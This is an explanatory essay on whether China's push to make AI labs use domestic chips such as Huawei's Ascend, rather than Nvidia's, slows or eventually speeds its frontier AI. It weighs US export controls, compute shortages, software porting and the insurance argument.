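# Does forcing labs onto weaker domestic hardware slow or speed a country's frontier AI?

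## What a domestic-chip mandate is, and what China has required

A domestic-chip mandate is a government rule, purchase condition or informal order that makes AI developers or data centres use domestically made chips, even where foreign ones are better. China is the main case. Since 2025 its authorities have steered the country's AI companies away from the American firm Nvidia, whose processors dominate the field, and towards Huawei and several smaller Chinese suppliers. The companies affected include the internet groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and younger labs such as DeepSeek.

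People disagree about how a domestic-chip mandate affects a country's frontier AI, meaning its most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some think worse chips simply mean later and weaker models. Others think guaranteed customers give Chinese chipmakers the experience they need to improve, so that the country eventually does better than it would have with imported chips. A third view is that the mandate matters less than how many chips China can make and how much computing its companies can rent abroad.

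### What the chips do

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called parameters, and running it means repeatedly multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip does many thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOPs) and call the amount available to a lab its compute.

Labs spend compute at three stages. Pre-training is the large first run, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. This can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and because the chips have to exchange results at every step, one slow link or faulty chip can hold up all the rest. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems, often by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the parameters. Inference is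 running the finished model for users. A single request needs only one or a few servers, so an operator with slower chips can make up much of the difference by buying more of them and paying a larger electricity bill. Adding chips works less well in pre-training, because each one has to stay synchronized with the others.

A chip's performance depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic speed. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast, stacked memory that holds a model's parameters and feeds them to the processor. If a model needs 100 gigabytes of parameters for each new fragment of text, and the memory delivers 3,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can read those parameters at most 30 times a second. A user will then see at most about 30 fragments a second, however fast the arithmetic. A chipmaker that cannot get good HBM will therefore sell slow chips even if its processors are fast.

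Switching to domestic chips also means changing software. A model's parameters are plain numbers and will load onto any chip with enough memory, but the code that multiplies them is specific to the hardware. Most AI code relies, directly or through other toolkits, on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which has a large stock of ready-made routines tuned to Nvidia's processors. Huawei's Ascend chips run different instructions and use a separate system, CANN. To move a training run from CUDA to CANN, engineers must find a counterpart for each routine, write the missing ones, retune how data moves through memory and between chips, and track down small numerical differences that can spoil a long run. Mixing the two kinds of chip in one data centre is also difficult, according to PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators ...*, which relays reporting by the South China Morning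 Post.

### The American controls

The United States restricts which chips Nvidia may sell to Chinese labs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has widened the restrictions, though unevenly. By October 2026 they barred Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip of the Blackwell generation, but officials considered licences for the older H200 case by case, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent the barred chips in data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia, and train on them from Beijing. BIS filed a rule to close this gap on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),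 exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China. The unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which is small for frontier training. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) stresses that the rule also tightens the conditions on which factories abroad may make and package chips for Chinese designers. The rule therefore restricts the supply of some domestic chips as well as Nvidia's.

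### China's measures since 2025

Beijing has published rather little of its policy, and outsiders know the strictest parts only through unnamed people who spoke to reporters. This makes the mandate hard to measure, because nobody outside can look up the exact scope of an unpublished order, and officials can relax it without announcing the change.

The first public step came on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, then the strongest AI chip that American rules let the company sell in China. The regulator announced the summons on its website and demanded an explanation of what it called "backdoor safety risks", Fortune (2025) reported, out of concern that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely. It cited China's laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to China Daily's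 *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The summons was an official demand for documents and did not ban purchases. The government put informal pressure on buyers during the same year, discouraging the big technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025).

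Reports of a national quota appeared at about the same time. Shanghai's municipal guidelines had set a 2025 target for more than half of the computing and storage chips in the city's AI data centres to be Chinese. PC Gamer reported that an adviser in the data-centre industry had told the South China Morning Post that this had become compulsory across the country. The national quota rests on that one person's word, so it is best treated as a reported instruction of uncertain force.

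Reuters reported much more drastic guidance on 5 November 2025, citing two sources. New data-centre projects that had received any state money were to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The guidance covered the H20 and also the more powerful H200 and B200, which American law then barred from China but which grey-market dealers there sold widely. The Jakarta Post notes that the sources did not name the issuing body and that it was unclear whether the order applied nationwide or only in some provinces. The order could still affect many projects, since most Chinese data centres have had some state funding, and AI data-centre projects had drawn more than $100 billion of it since 2021. At least one private company's project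 in the north-west, which had planned to use Nvidia chips, went on hold. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the ban as in force with no end date, but also with the qualifier "reportedly".

In January 2026 Washington began to consider licences for the H200, which it had previously barred. It later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Hardly any of the chips arrived in the first half of the year. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Reporters described Beijing withholding import approval, but no published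 ban. By November some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for that approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese reluctance may not fully explain the early shortfall, because the American licences also carried security conditions and a 25% tariff.

Two public statements followed in May. On 22 May Li Chao, spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, told a press conference that the commission guides the adaptation of Chinese models to Chinese chips. GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026) carries the remarks. They set no deadline, quota or penalty, and a company that ignored them would break no rule.

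The other, more concrete measure came four days later, when two state assessment centres added a category for AI training and inference chips to their "secure and reliable" list, a published catalogue that began in December 2023 with processors, operating systems and databases. According to World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips*, chipmakers submit products for testing voluntarily, and a pass lasts three years. The list includes Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910, two Alibaba chips and products from five smaller firms, but nothing from Cambricon, one of the best-known Chinese AI chipmakers. Government agencies and state-owned enterprises often have to buy from catalogues of this kind. Commercial cloud companies do not, and they still choose chips by performance, price, software and availability. Of these measures, this is the closest to a published national purchasing rule on AI chips,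 but it largely does not apply to the companies that train China's best models.

Those companies deal with officials more directly. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, among others, that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, while Beijing wanted them to put Chinese processors first for inference. The split makes technical sense because it is much easier to run a finished model on slower chips than to train a new one. AsiaOne repeats the report and adds that several large internet companies did receive about 10,000 H200s each in the months before November. In September the industry ministry asked companies how many of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 they planned to buy, and told some that it intended to approve the purchases. The RTX PRO 5500 is a chip for high-end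 professional computers, far less suited to large training clusters. AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) notes that Reuters, which relayed this account, could not verify it. If the account is right, officials in practice negotiate permissions under the mandate for each company and chip, and they relax it when computing power runs short.

### Mandate and foreign denial

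A Chinese lab can end up using Huawei chips because its own government keeps it from buying Nvidia's, or because the United States will not let Nvidia sell to it. The engineers work with the same hardware either way, and outsiders can't tell from a delayed model which policy caused the delay. But only the delay caused by Beijing's policy is an effect of the mandate, and only that part would disappear if Beijing ended it.

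After the November 2026 US rule on rented computing, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began to move part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers, according to four people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget. The companies had not settled the amounts because they did not yet know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. This is a fairly clear case of foreign denial, since the companies were reacting to Washington, so attributing all of China's domestic chip purchases to the mandate would wrongly include this money.

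The H200 comes closest to a case where the main obstacle to buying a chip was Chinese rather than American. American licences existed for much of 2026, and buyers wanted the chip. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. The case became less clear in November, when Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed H200s to China and did not explain why.

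A domestic-chip mandate should be judged against the best foreign chips that labs could have obtained without it. For Chinese labs, these were the H20 in 2025 and the H200 for most of 2026, along with whatever the grey market and overseas data centres could provide at the time. Suppose a lab wants 100 units of compute, American rules limit it to 40, and its own government's preference for domestic chips brings that down to 30. The mandate has reduced its compute by 10 units. Comparing Huawei's chips with Nvidia's best would put the loss at about 70, and would blame Beijing for the 60 units lost to American rules.

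Some evidence suggests that Chinese labs would choose Nvidia chips if they could. Nvidia puts its share of the Chinese AI chip market at 95% in 2022, the year the American controls began. When both governments seemed likely to allow the RTX PRO 5500, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of them, worth over $35 billion at list price. Those orders probably overstate demand, because Nvidia had told partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of what they requested, BNN Bloomberg reported, and buyers who expect rationing have reason to ask for too much. Chinese companies would also buy some domestic chips without an order from Beijing. Alibaba designs its own AI chips, Tencent has a stake in the chipmaker Enflame, and frequent changes in American rules give any Chinese company reason to keep a second supplier. The mandate's effect is limited to the domestic purchases that companies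 would not have made for these reasons or because of American controls.

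## The case that a mandate slows frontier AI

Several analysts argue that China's mandate slows its frontier AI, or at least risks doing so. In *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, Wendy Chang of the Berlin think tank MERICS calls China's push for home-made chips "a giant bet" that they can compete and that AI development will not suffer. In *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026), the research firm Trivium China calls the refusal to admit Nvidia's H200 a huge mistake that protects chipmakers while directly hurting the companies that make models. Wang and Delach survey Chinese media and policy commentary in *Acceleration or Autonomy* and describe a camp that wanted to buy H200s because labs without them train more slowly and can serve fewer users.

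These writers each give part of an argument. Put together in its strongest form, it runs like this:

1. Progress at the frontier depends mainly on compute.
2. Domestic chips give a lab less compute for its money, and less in any given month.
3. Most of a lab's compute goes on experiments, so a shortage holds back research as well as the next big model.
4. Engineers who are moving code to a new chip are not improving models.
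5. A lab with too few chips to serve its customers earns less, and has less to spend on the next model.

A government that forces its labs onto domestic chips therefore delays its own frontier AI.

### Compute and the frontier

The fullest argument that compute decides who can compete is in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese startups MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI examines whether a lab that far behind could make up the difference by using its compute better.

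A lab limited to weaker hardware could invent better algorithms, but the richer labs also have strong researchers, and more compute to test ideas with. It could copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy its methods too, especially if it publishes its models. If both sides gain equally from a new technique, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, does help the follower more. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and acknowledges that the evidence is patchy. A leader can also limit distillation by keeping its best model private.

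At a Beijing conference, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Speakers there named limited compute and American export controls as the main obstacles.

Chinese models had not clearly fallen further behind by the spring of 2026, which is a problem for this part of the argument. Epoch AI's explanation is that the gap in total compute had probably not changed much either. That fits the argument, but it is a weak guess, since most labs do not publish their compute budgets.

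### Money and months

MERICS describes China's AI chips as neither as good nor as plentiful as Western ones. Many also use more electricity for the same work, and the government offers energy subsidies to data centres that accept them. The subsidies move part of the cost from the data centres to the state, but the country must still supply the extra electricity. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that practitioners at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 repeatedly put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. One practitioner called the chips "less than H100", referring to an Nvidia processor from 2022.

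Slower chips matter less to a lab that can buy as many as it likes. Suppose a training run takes 30 days on 10,000 imported chips, and a domestic chip does half as much useful work. The lab can run 10,000 domestic chips for 60 days, or 20,000 for 30 days if the larger cluster loses no extra time to synchronization. But if the country makes too few chips for the lab to get the second 10,000, the lab has to wait. Huawei's strategy of linking very large numbers of weaker chips worsens the shortage, as MERICS points out, because it uses up more of a supply that already falls well short of demand.

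Imports would have added a lot to that supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) estimates that three million H200s delivered in 2026 would have given China more computing power that year than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Nobody knows whether Nvidia would have sold that many, so a more cautious comparison uses the 600,000 or so H200s held up in Hong Kong. The Council's middle estimate, which is already at the high end of public figures, is that Huawei will make a million AI chips in 2026. If each does about 60% of the work of an H100, as DeepSeek's researchers found for Huawei's 910C, that output equals about 600,000 H100s. The H200 is at least as good as the H100, so the chips held in Hong Kong would have provided roughly as much computing power as a year of Huawei's output. This estimate is rough and leaves out China's other chipmakers,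 but the loss is clearly not small.

### Experiments and engineers

AI labs need chips for much more than the final training run of a headline model. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those figures with estimates of what the companies' released models had cost to train. Final runs accounted for about 23% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was about 10%. The rest went on trying out ideas at various scales, generating training data, and training models that the companies never released.

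In the earlier example, the government's preference for domestic chips cuts the lab's compute from 40 units to 30. Suppose the lab spends all its compute on research and development, in the same proportions as Z.ai. The final training run takes about 5 of the original 40 units, so cancelling it would recover only half of the loss. If the lab protects that run, everything else has to shrink from 35 units to 25, a cut of 29%. The lab then tests fewer ideas, or tests them at smaller scales where the results are less reliable. Its next model may still come out on time, with the damage showing up in the one after that, so the release schedule can look normal for a while after compute becomes scarce.

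These shares have wide error margins. They also measure spending, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final run probably accounts for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. Another objection is that a lab behind the frontier can skip many experiments by watching what works for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

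Serving customers takes chips that a lab could otherwise use for research. At the January conference in Beijing, Lin said that American labs put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while Alibaba's delivery commitments already used up most of its compute (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026, translated transcript). So even a mandate that covers only inference can slow research if the lab has too few domestic chips to serve its customers and has to use chips it would rather keep for experiments.

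The engineering time a mandate takes up is harder to measure. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society, a policy institute, counts the hours spent adapting models to Chinese chips as a second burden on top of the shortage of computing power. Job advertisements show that companies are hiring for this work. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, quote a ByteDance advertisement that gives priority to people who can optimize training and inference on Ascend and Cambricon chips. The same team would otherwise be making ByteDance's Nvidia clusters faster, so this work comes at the expense of better models. Some of it is done only once, because engineers can reuse a routine they have written for Ascend. How much they have to repeat depends on how often the chips change.

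### Lost revenue

Trivium China objects mainly on commercial grounds. Its analysts write that Chinese models have stayed close to the American frontier, but that Chinese labs earn roughly a hundredth of what their American rivals do, and that the industry has been warning for months that it lacks the chips to serve its customers. In their view, Beijing is "starving its only customers", because a domestic chip industry needs those labs as buyers.

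There is good evidence that the labs were turning business away. Caixin Global (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026 MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, each had outages, rationed their services or raised prices because they were short of computing power. The Wire China reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent each raised prices several times from late March, by as much as fourfold for one Tencent model.

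Even so, this is the weakest premise in the argument. A shortage of chips cannot explain much of a hundredfold revenue gap, because a lab that could serve twice as many customers at the same prices would earn only about twice as much. Low spending by customers in China explains more of it. Graylin reports that text and general-assistant services earn little within China, and that labs increasingly rely on sales abroad. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told the Beijing conference that American businesses are more willing to pay.

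Research spending also doesn't depend closely on revenue. Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion in 2025 (before interest, tax and depreciation) on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI compiled, and it spent $4.1 billion on training. Investors covered the difference. Chinese startups may depend more on their own sales because they have much less access to capital, as the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026. But Chan (2026) treats the lack of capital as a separate cause of the labs' compute shortage, alongside American controls and the quality and scarcity of domestic chips. The labs would still be short of money if the government dropped its mandate. The argument is stronger if it relies on the mandate's effects on experiments and engineering time and treats lost revenue as a smaller, additional effect.

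### Who caused the shortage

Some evidence of harm comes from Chinese companies' earnings calls in November 2026. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said on 18 November that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that products and services would suffer in 2027 and that cloud revenue growth could slow to between 30% and 45% (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Among smaller labs, AsiaOne reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model and that Moonshot had warned that its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months.

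All of these complaints were about the American rule on rented computing. They show that labs slow down when they lose access to advanced chips, but not that Beijing's mandate took those chips away.

The same calls contain some evidence that a mandate would not slow frontier AI. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, expected no effect on the cloud business, because it mostly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. Wu said that Alibaba's own chips could already train very large models, but he did not expect production to ramp up until 2027 or 2028. He also has a reason to praise the chips, because Alibaba plans to list its chip division in Hong Kong.

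The H200 is still the most likely case of the mandate itself reducing labs' compute, though Beijing was not the only obstacle. Brookings says no H200s had been sold by mid-May because of Chinese objections. But Trivium China relays a complaint from the state-owned Global Times that Nvidia wanted non-refundable payment in advance, which is a poor deal for a buyer who expects Washington to change its mind. Wang and Delach add that Beijing had authorized 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance early in the year, but the US State Department then held up the licences.

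The mandate had also barely affected frontier pre-training by the middle of 2026. Wu, Denain and Ho's best guess is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. Graylin heard in Shanghai that frontier training still relied mostly on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which labs used through partners abroad. Until then, any slowing would have been indirect, because serving customers crowded out research and the mandate took up engineers' time. As the overseas route closes, the same mandate could slow labs more, since they have fewer ways around it.

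### What would refute it

The fact that Chinese labs have stayed within months of the American frontier is only weak evidence that a mandate doesn't slow frontier AI, though people often cite it. The labs did most of their largest training runs on Nvidia chips, so their record is little evidence of how a lab would do without them. They might also have been closer to the frontier without the mandate.

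A better test would be a lab that moves its whole research programme to domestic chips, including the experiments, and keeps pace with rivals of similar size and budget that still use Nvidia's. Training one large model on domestic chips would not be enough if the lab had first developed the recipe on Nvidia hardware. If Beijing released the H200s, and the companies that received large numbers of them did no better over the next year than those that did not, compute would matter less than this view implies. The 10,000 or so that several companies have received are too few to settle the question, since the largest American data centre held the equivalent of about 275,000 in late 2025.

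The American rule may provide a third test in 2027. If Washington enforces it strictly, more Chinese labs will have to train on domestic chips, whatever Beijing wants. If their models keep pace anyway, that would be strong evidence against the claim that weaker hardware slows a lab. If they fall behind, that would support the claim, but Washington would still be mostly responsible for the delay.

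## The case that a mandate speeds it in the end

Defenders of the mandate mostly accept that it sets labs back at first, but they expect the country to gain more later. They give three reasons, which speeches and press commentary tend to run together: domestic chipmakers learn from guaranteed customers, labs have a fallback if foreign supply stops, and the country no longer depends on a foreign-controlled platform. Each can be true without the others, and their benefits would come over different periods.

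These arguments can also all be true and help only Huawei. A mandate speeds up frontier AI only if Chinese labs at some point have better models than they would have had by buying whatever chips they could get.

### Learning from demanding users

A new chip's software improves as people use it, but few people want to use it while the software is poor. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Each lab would rather let somebody else find the faults. Global Neighbours' *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* quotes Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, as saying in September 2025 that "software ecosystems are built by use." He argued that engineers would eventually switch if Nvidia's chips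 became unavailable. A mandate spreads the work of finding faults across many labs and gives chipmakers revenue and bug reports.

DeepSeek is the best example of how a serious user can improve the software for a chip. On 30 September 2026 it announced programming tools that it had developed with Huawei for Ascend chips (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*, 2026). One was TileLang, a language for writing the routines that do a model's arithmetic. Others handle matrix multiplication, communication between chips, and attention, the step that determines which earlier words matter for the next one. DeepSeek published six such tools that month, each a counterpart to one it had already released for Nvidia's chips (赵, *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, 2026). After an update in late November, the software used 98.5% of the chip's computing power while reading a prompt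 and 86.1% while writing an answer.

On 1 December DeepSeek went further and published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model to customers on Huawei's Ascend 950. The code is part of DeepInfer, a system for running trained models that TechNode covered in October in *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). The release includes the arithmetic routines, communication between chips, memory management and scheduling, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The scheduler prepares the next batch of requests while the chip works on the current one, so the chip spends less time idle. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and change the code, including commercially.

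A company that has Ascend 950 chips and wants to run V4.1 Flash can now skip most of the low-level work of writing and tuning those routines. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst quoted in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), thinks small and medium-sized teams will gain most. A team with a differently structured model or Cambricon chips can reuse less of the code.

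Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, told the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily that DeepSeek had also not fully released its distributed cache, its load balancing, or the software that splits reading and writing between machines (科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026)). In DeepSeek's operating data, 97.2% of the input repeated text that the system had already processed and stored. Only the other 2.8% needed fresh work, so a chip could take in about 36 times as much input as it could without the cache. A new user has to build a similar cache to get close to DeepSeek's results.

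A contributor to 钛媒体 calculated in *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* that the Ascend chip has 17.9% of the raw computing power of an unnamed rival but delivers 36.9% of its output, and credited the software with the difference. That probably gives the software too much credit, because serving a model often depends more on memory than on raw computing power. In the same article, the gap between the two chips is only 7% with 8 users but 64% with 256, which suggests that raw computing power is not the limit when the load is light.

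DeepSeek is also influencing the hardware. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the lab was working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips. Huawei engineers have worked in DeepSeek's offices on faster AI calculations, data transfer between processors and training efficiency, according to a summary of that report in EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips*. Some Chinese chipmakers used to finish a design before adapting models to it. A lab that tells them early where its models get stuck can help them avoid building those problems into a generation of chips.

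None of this proves that Huawei needed a mandate. American export controls alone gave DeepSeek reason to work with Huawei, and DeepSeek is still looking for Nvidia chips. It is also reportedly developing its own chip (Sohail, 2026, *DeepSeek Looks To Sidestep Huawei As It Begins In-House AI Chip Journey*). Nvidia's American rival AMD improved its software without captive customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that AMD's chips ran DeepSeek V4 more than 100 times faster 26 days after the model's launch than at launch. But their initial speed was very low, and AMD's chips are good enough that some customers choose them freely, whereas far fewer would choose a chip a third as fast as its rival.

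Demand for Huawei's chips also exceeds supply. Asked in September 2026 how he would persuade labs to train on Ascend, Xu said it depended less on how hard Huawei pushed them than on how much it could supply, according to an interview transcript in 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). A mandate brings in little extra revenue for a company that already sells everything it makes, but it could still encourage investment, because a new factory takes years to build and its owners want to know that customers will stay if Nvidia comes back.

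Learning to run inference on domestic chips can help frontier models soonest because, as Zhong points out, it can free high-end chips for research on the next model. That could work within months, and it would address the complaint that Alibaba's customers use up the compute its researchers need. But the gain depends on labs having domestic chips in addition to foreign ones. If the same policy keeps H200s out of the country, labs may end up with fewer chips in total.

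Over a longer period, the software has to improve for training as well as inference, and the chips have to get better. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon, said in the same interview that the software gap had shrunk greatly in 18 months, partly because frontier labs now write more of their own low-level code. He has an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek's tools also suggest that the gap is shrinking. Software gains are limited, however, because a routine that already uses 98.5% of a chip's computing power can hardly be improved.

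Better hardware takes longer because designing a chip usually takes two years or more, so most of what Huawei learned from DeepSeek in 2026 will appear in chips sold from about 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both performance per chip and total computing power produced. This is largely because China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and customer feedback will not change that. If they are right, learning will leave Chinese labs better off this decade than they would be with unimproved domestic chips, but worse off than with good access to Nvidia's. The learning argument then depends on whether labs can rely on that access.

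### Insurance against a cut-off

Xu told the same interviewers that Chinese chips might be less advanced, but at least their supply was assured and buyers would not have to worry about it every day. This is an argument for accepting a known loss now to avoid a larger one later. By this reasoning, the mandate is worth it if the loss it causes is smaller than the chance of a cut-off multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent, which is only part of the total because domestic chips would not fully replace foreign ones.

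Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a mandate delays the country's best models by 3 months whether or not foreign supply is cut off. In a cut-off, labs that have never used domestic chips fall back by 18 months, while labs with working software and domestic suppliers fall back by 6. Preparation then saves 12 months, so the mandate breaks even if the chance of a cut-off is 25%. At 50%, it saves 6 months on average, for a net gain of 3. At 10%, it saves only 1.2 months on average, so the net effect is a loss of 1.8. Counting all 18 months as saved would overstate the mandate's benefit and put the break-even chance at about 17%, because prepared labs still lose 6 months.

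Some companies already buy this insurance themselves, but they are likely to buy too little. A lab that spends months fixing Ascend's software pays the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit, particularly if it publishes the code as DeepSeek did. That is a reasonable case for government involvement, but it supports paying labs to do the work at least as well as it supports restricting what they can buy.

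A country that fears a cut-off can also protect itself more easily by importing as many chips as possible beforehand, since chips already installed keep working. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would have served this purpose, and keeping them out made Chinese labs more exposed in the short run. Some labs with plenty of Nvidia chips probably would not bother with Ascend, as a defender of the mandate could argue, but DeepSeek published its Ascend tools while it was still trying to buy from Nvidia.

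The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing supports part of the insurance argument by showing that the risk was real. Two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia published a forecast that assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China for the quarter (Chen, 2026, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*).

The preparation had helped with inference but hardly yet with training. DeepSeek was already serving customers on Ascend, and Tencent expected its cloud business to cope. But Huawei's main training system, built on the Ascend 950DT chip, was still in testing in September, and Xu expected large-scale supply only around the turn of the year. Tencent and Alibaba both warned of delays or weaker services. The rule also restricted some of the domestic suppliers that were supposed to provide the insurance.

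One cut-off does not show that Beijing's protection was worth the delay. The mandate may have made the rule easier to adopt, because Washington had fewer sales to lose once Beijing was refusing the H200. As insurance, the mandate raises frontier capability only if foreign supply stays restricted until after domestic chips can handle large training runs, and those runs work well enough to make up for the earlier delay. That could happen between 2027 and 2030. If Washington reopens sales before then, most of the delay will have brought no benefit.

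### Leaving another country's platform

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang made the political case at a summit in Fuzhou on 29 April 2026. He said Chinese AI must innovate independently to have "the confidence to withstand any containment or suppression" (translation by Trivium China), and he called for breakthroughs at every stage of the technology. Xinhua's official report, *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026), gives equal weight to international cooperation, so the stated policy is not isolation.

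This argument differs from the insurance one because independence would be worth something to Beijing even if Washington promised never to restrict another chip. Nvidia's position rests on its CUDA software as well as its fast processors. Every routine engineers write for CUDA makes Nvidia the easier choice for the next lab. No single lab gains much by switching on its own, but a government can push many of them to switch at once. Xu also made this point, saying that software would not be a problem if Chinese companies "can pull together".

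So far they are moving to several platforms. When the Chinese company SenseTime released a model in November 2026, more than ten domestic chipmakers had adapted their products to run it on the first day, Chen reports. This gives customers a choice, but a state research academy cited in the same article says that the chipmakers' software remains relatively closed and that moving models between platforms is expensive. Engineers who fix a fault in Huawei's software do little for users of Cambricon's, so matching CUDA will take longer than if all the users shared one platform.

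Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued since 2025 that if Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they will build a replacement. He has a commercial interest in this argument, since it supports letting Nvidia sell in China again. Kyle Chan, who does not sell chips, made a similar point to Congress. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) quotes his testimony that American controls had stimulated China's semiconductor efforts.

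Both men were talking about American controls. The same reasoning applies when Beijing closes the market, but it also implies that the mandate is partly redundant, because Huawei already has captive customers whenever Washington refuses to let Nvidia sell. The mandate adds most when Washington allows sales, as it did with the H200. Huang's prediction is about a rival chipmaker, so it could come true while Chinese models fall further behind.

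Sun describes how Chinese cities reinforce the shift to domestic chips with subsidies. A development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses domestic chips and 30% if it does not, and Hangzhou offers 30% and 20%. The incentive is weak for frontier labs because the Beijing zone limits refunds to 20 million yuan per company. If the same limit covers both rates, a company spending more than about 67 million yuan gets the same amount either way. Smaller companies do have a reason to switch, and Sun argues that their engineering then becomes so closely tied to the subsidized platform that leaving is expensive. They then depend on domestic suppliers instead of Nvidia. Sun thinks the arrangement lasts only while domestic computing is good enough to produce competitive models.

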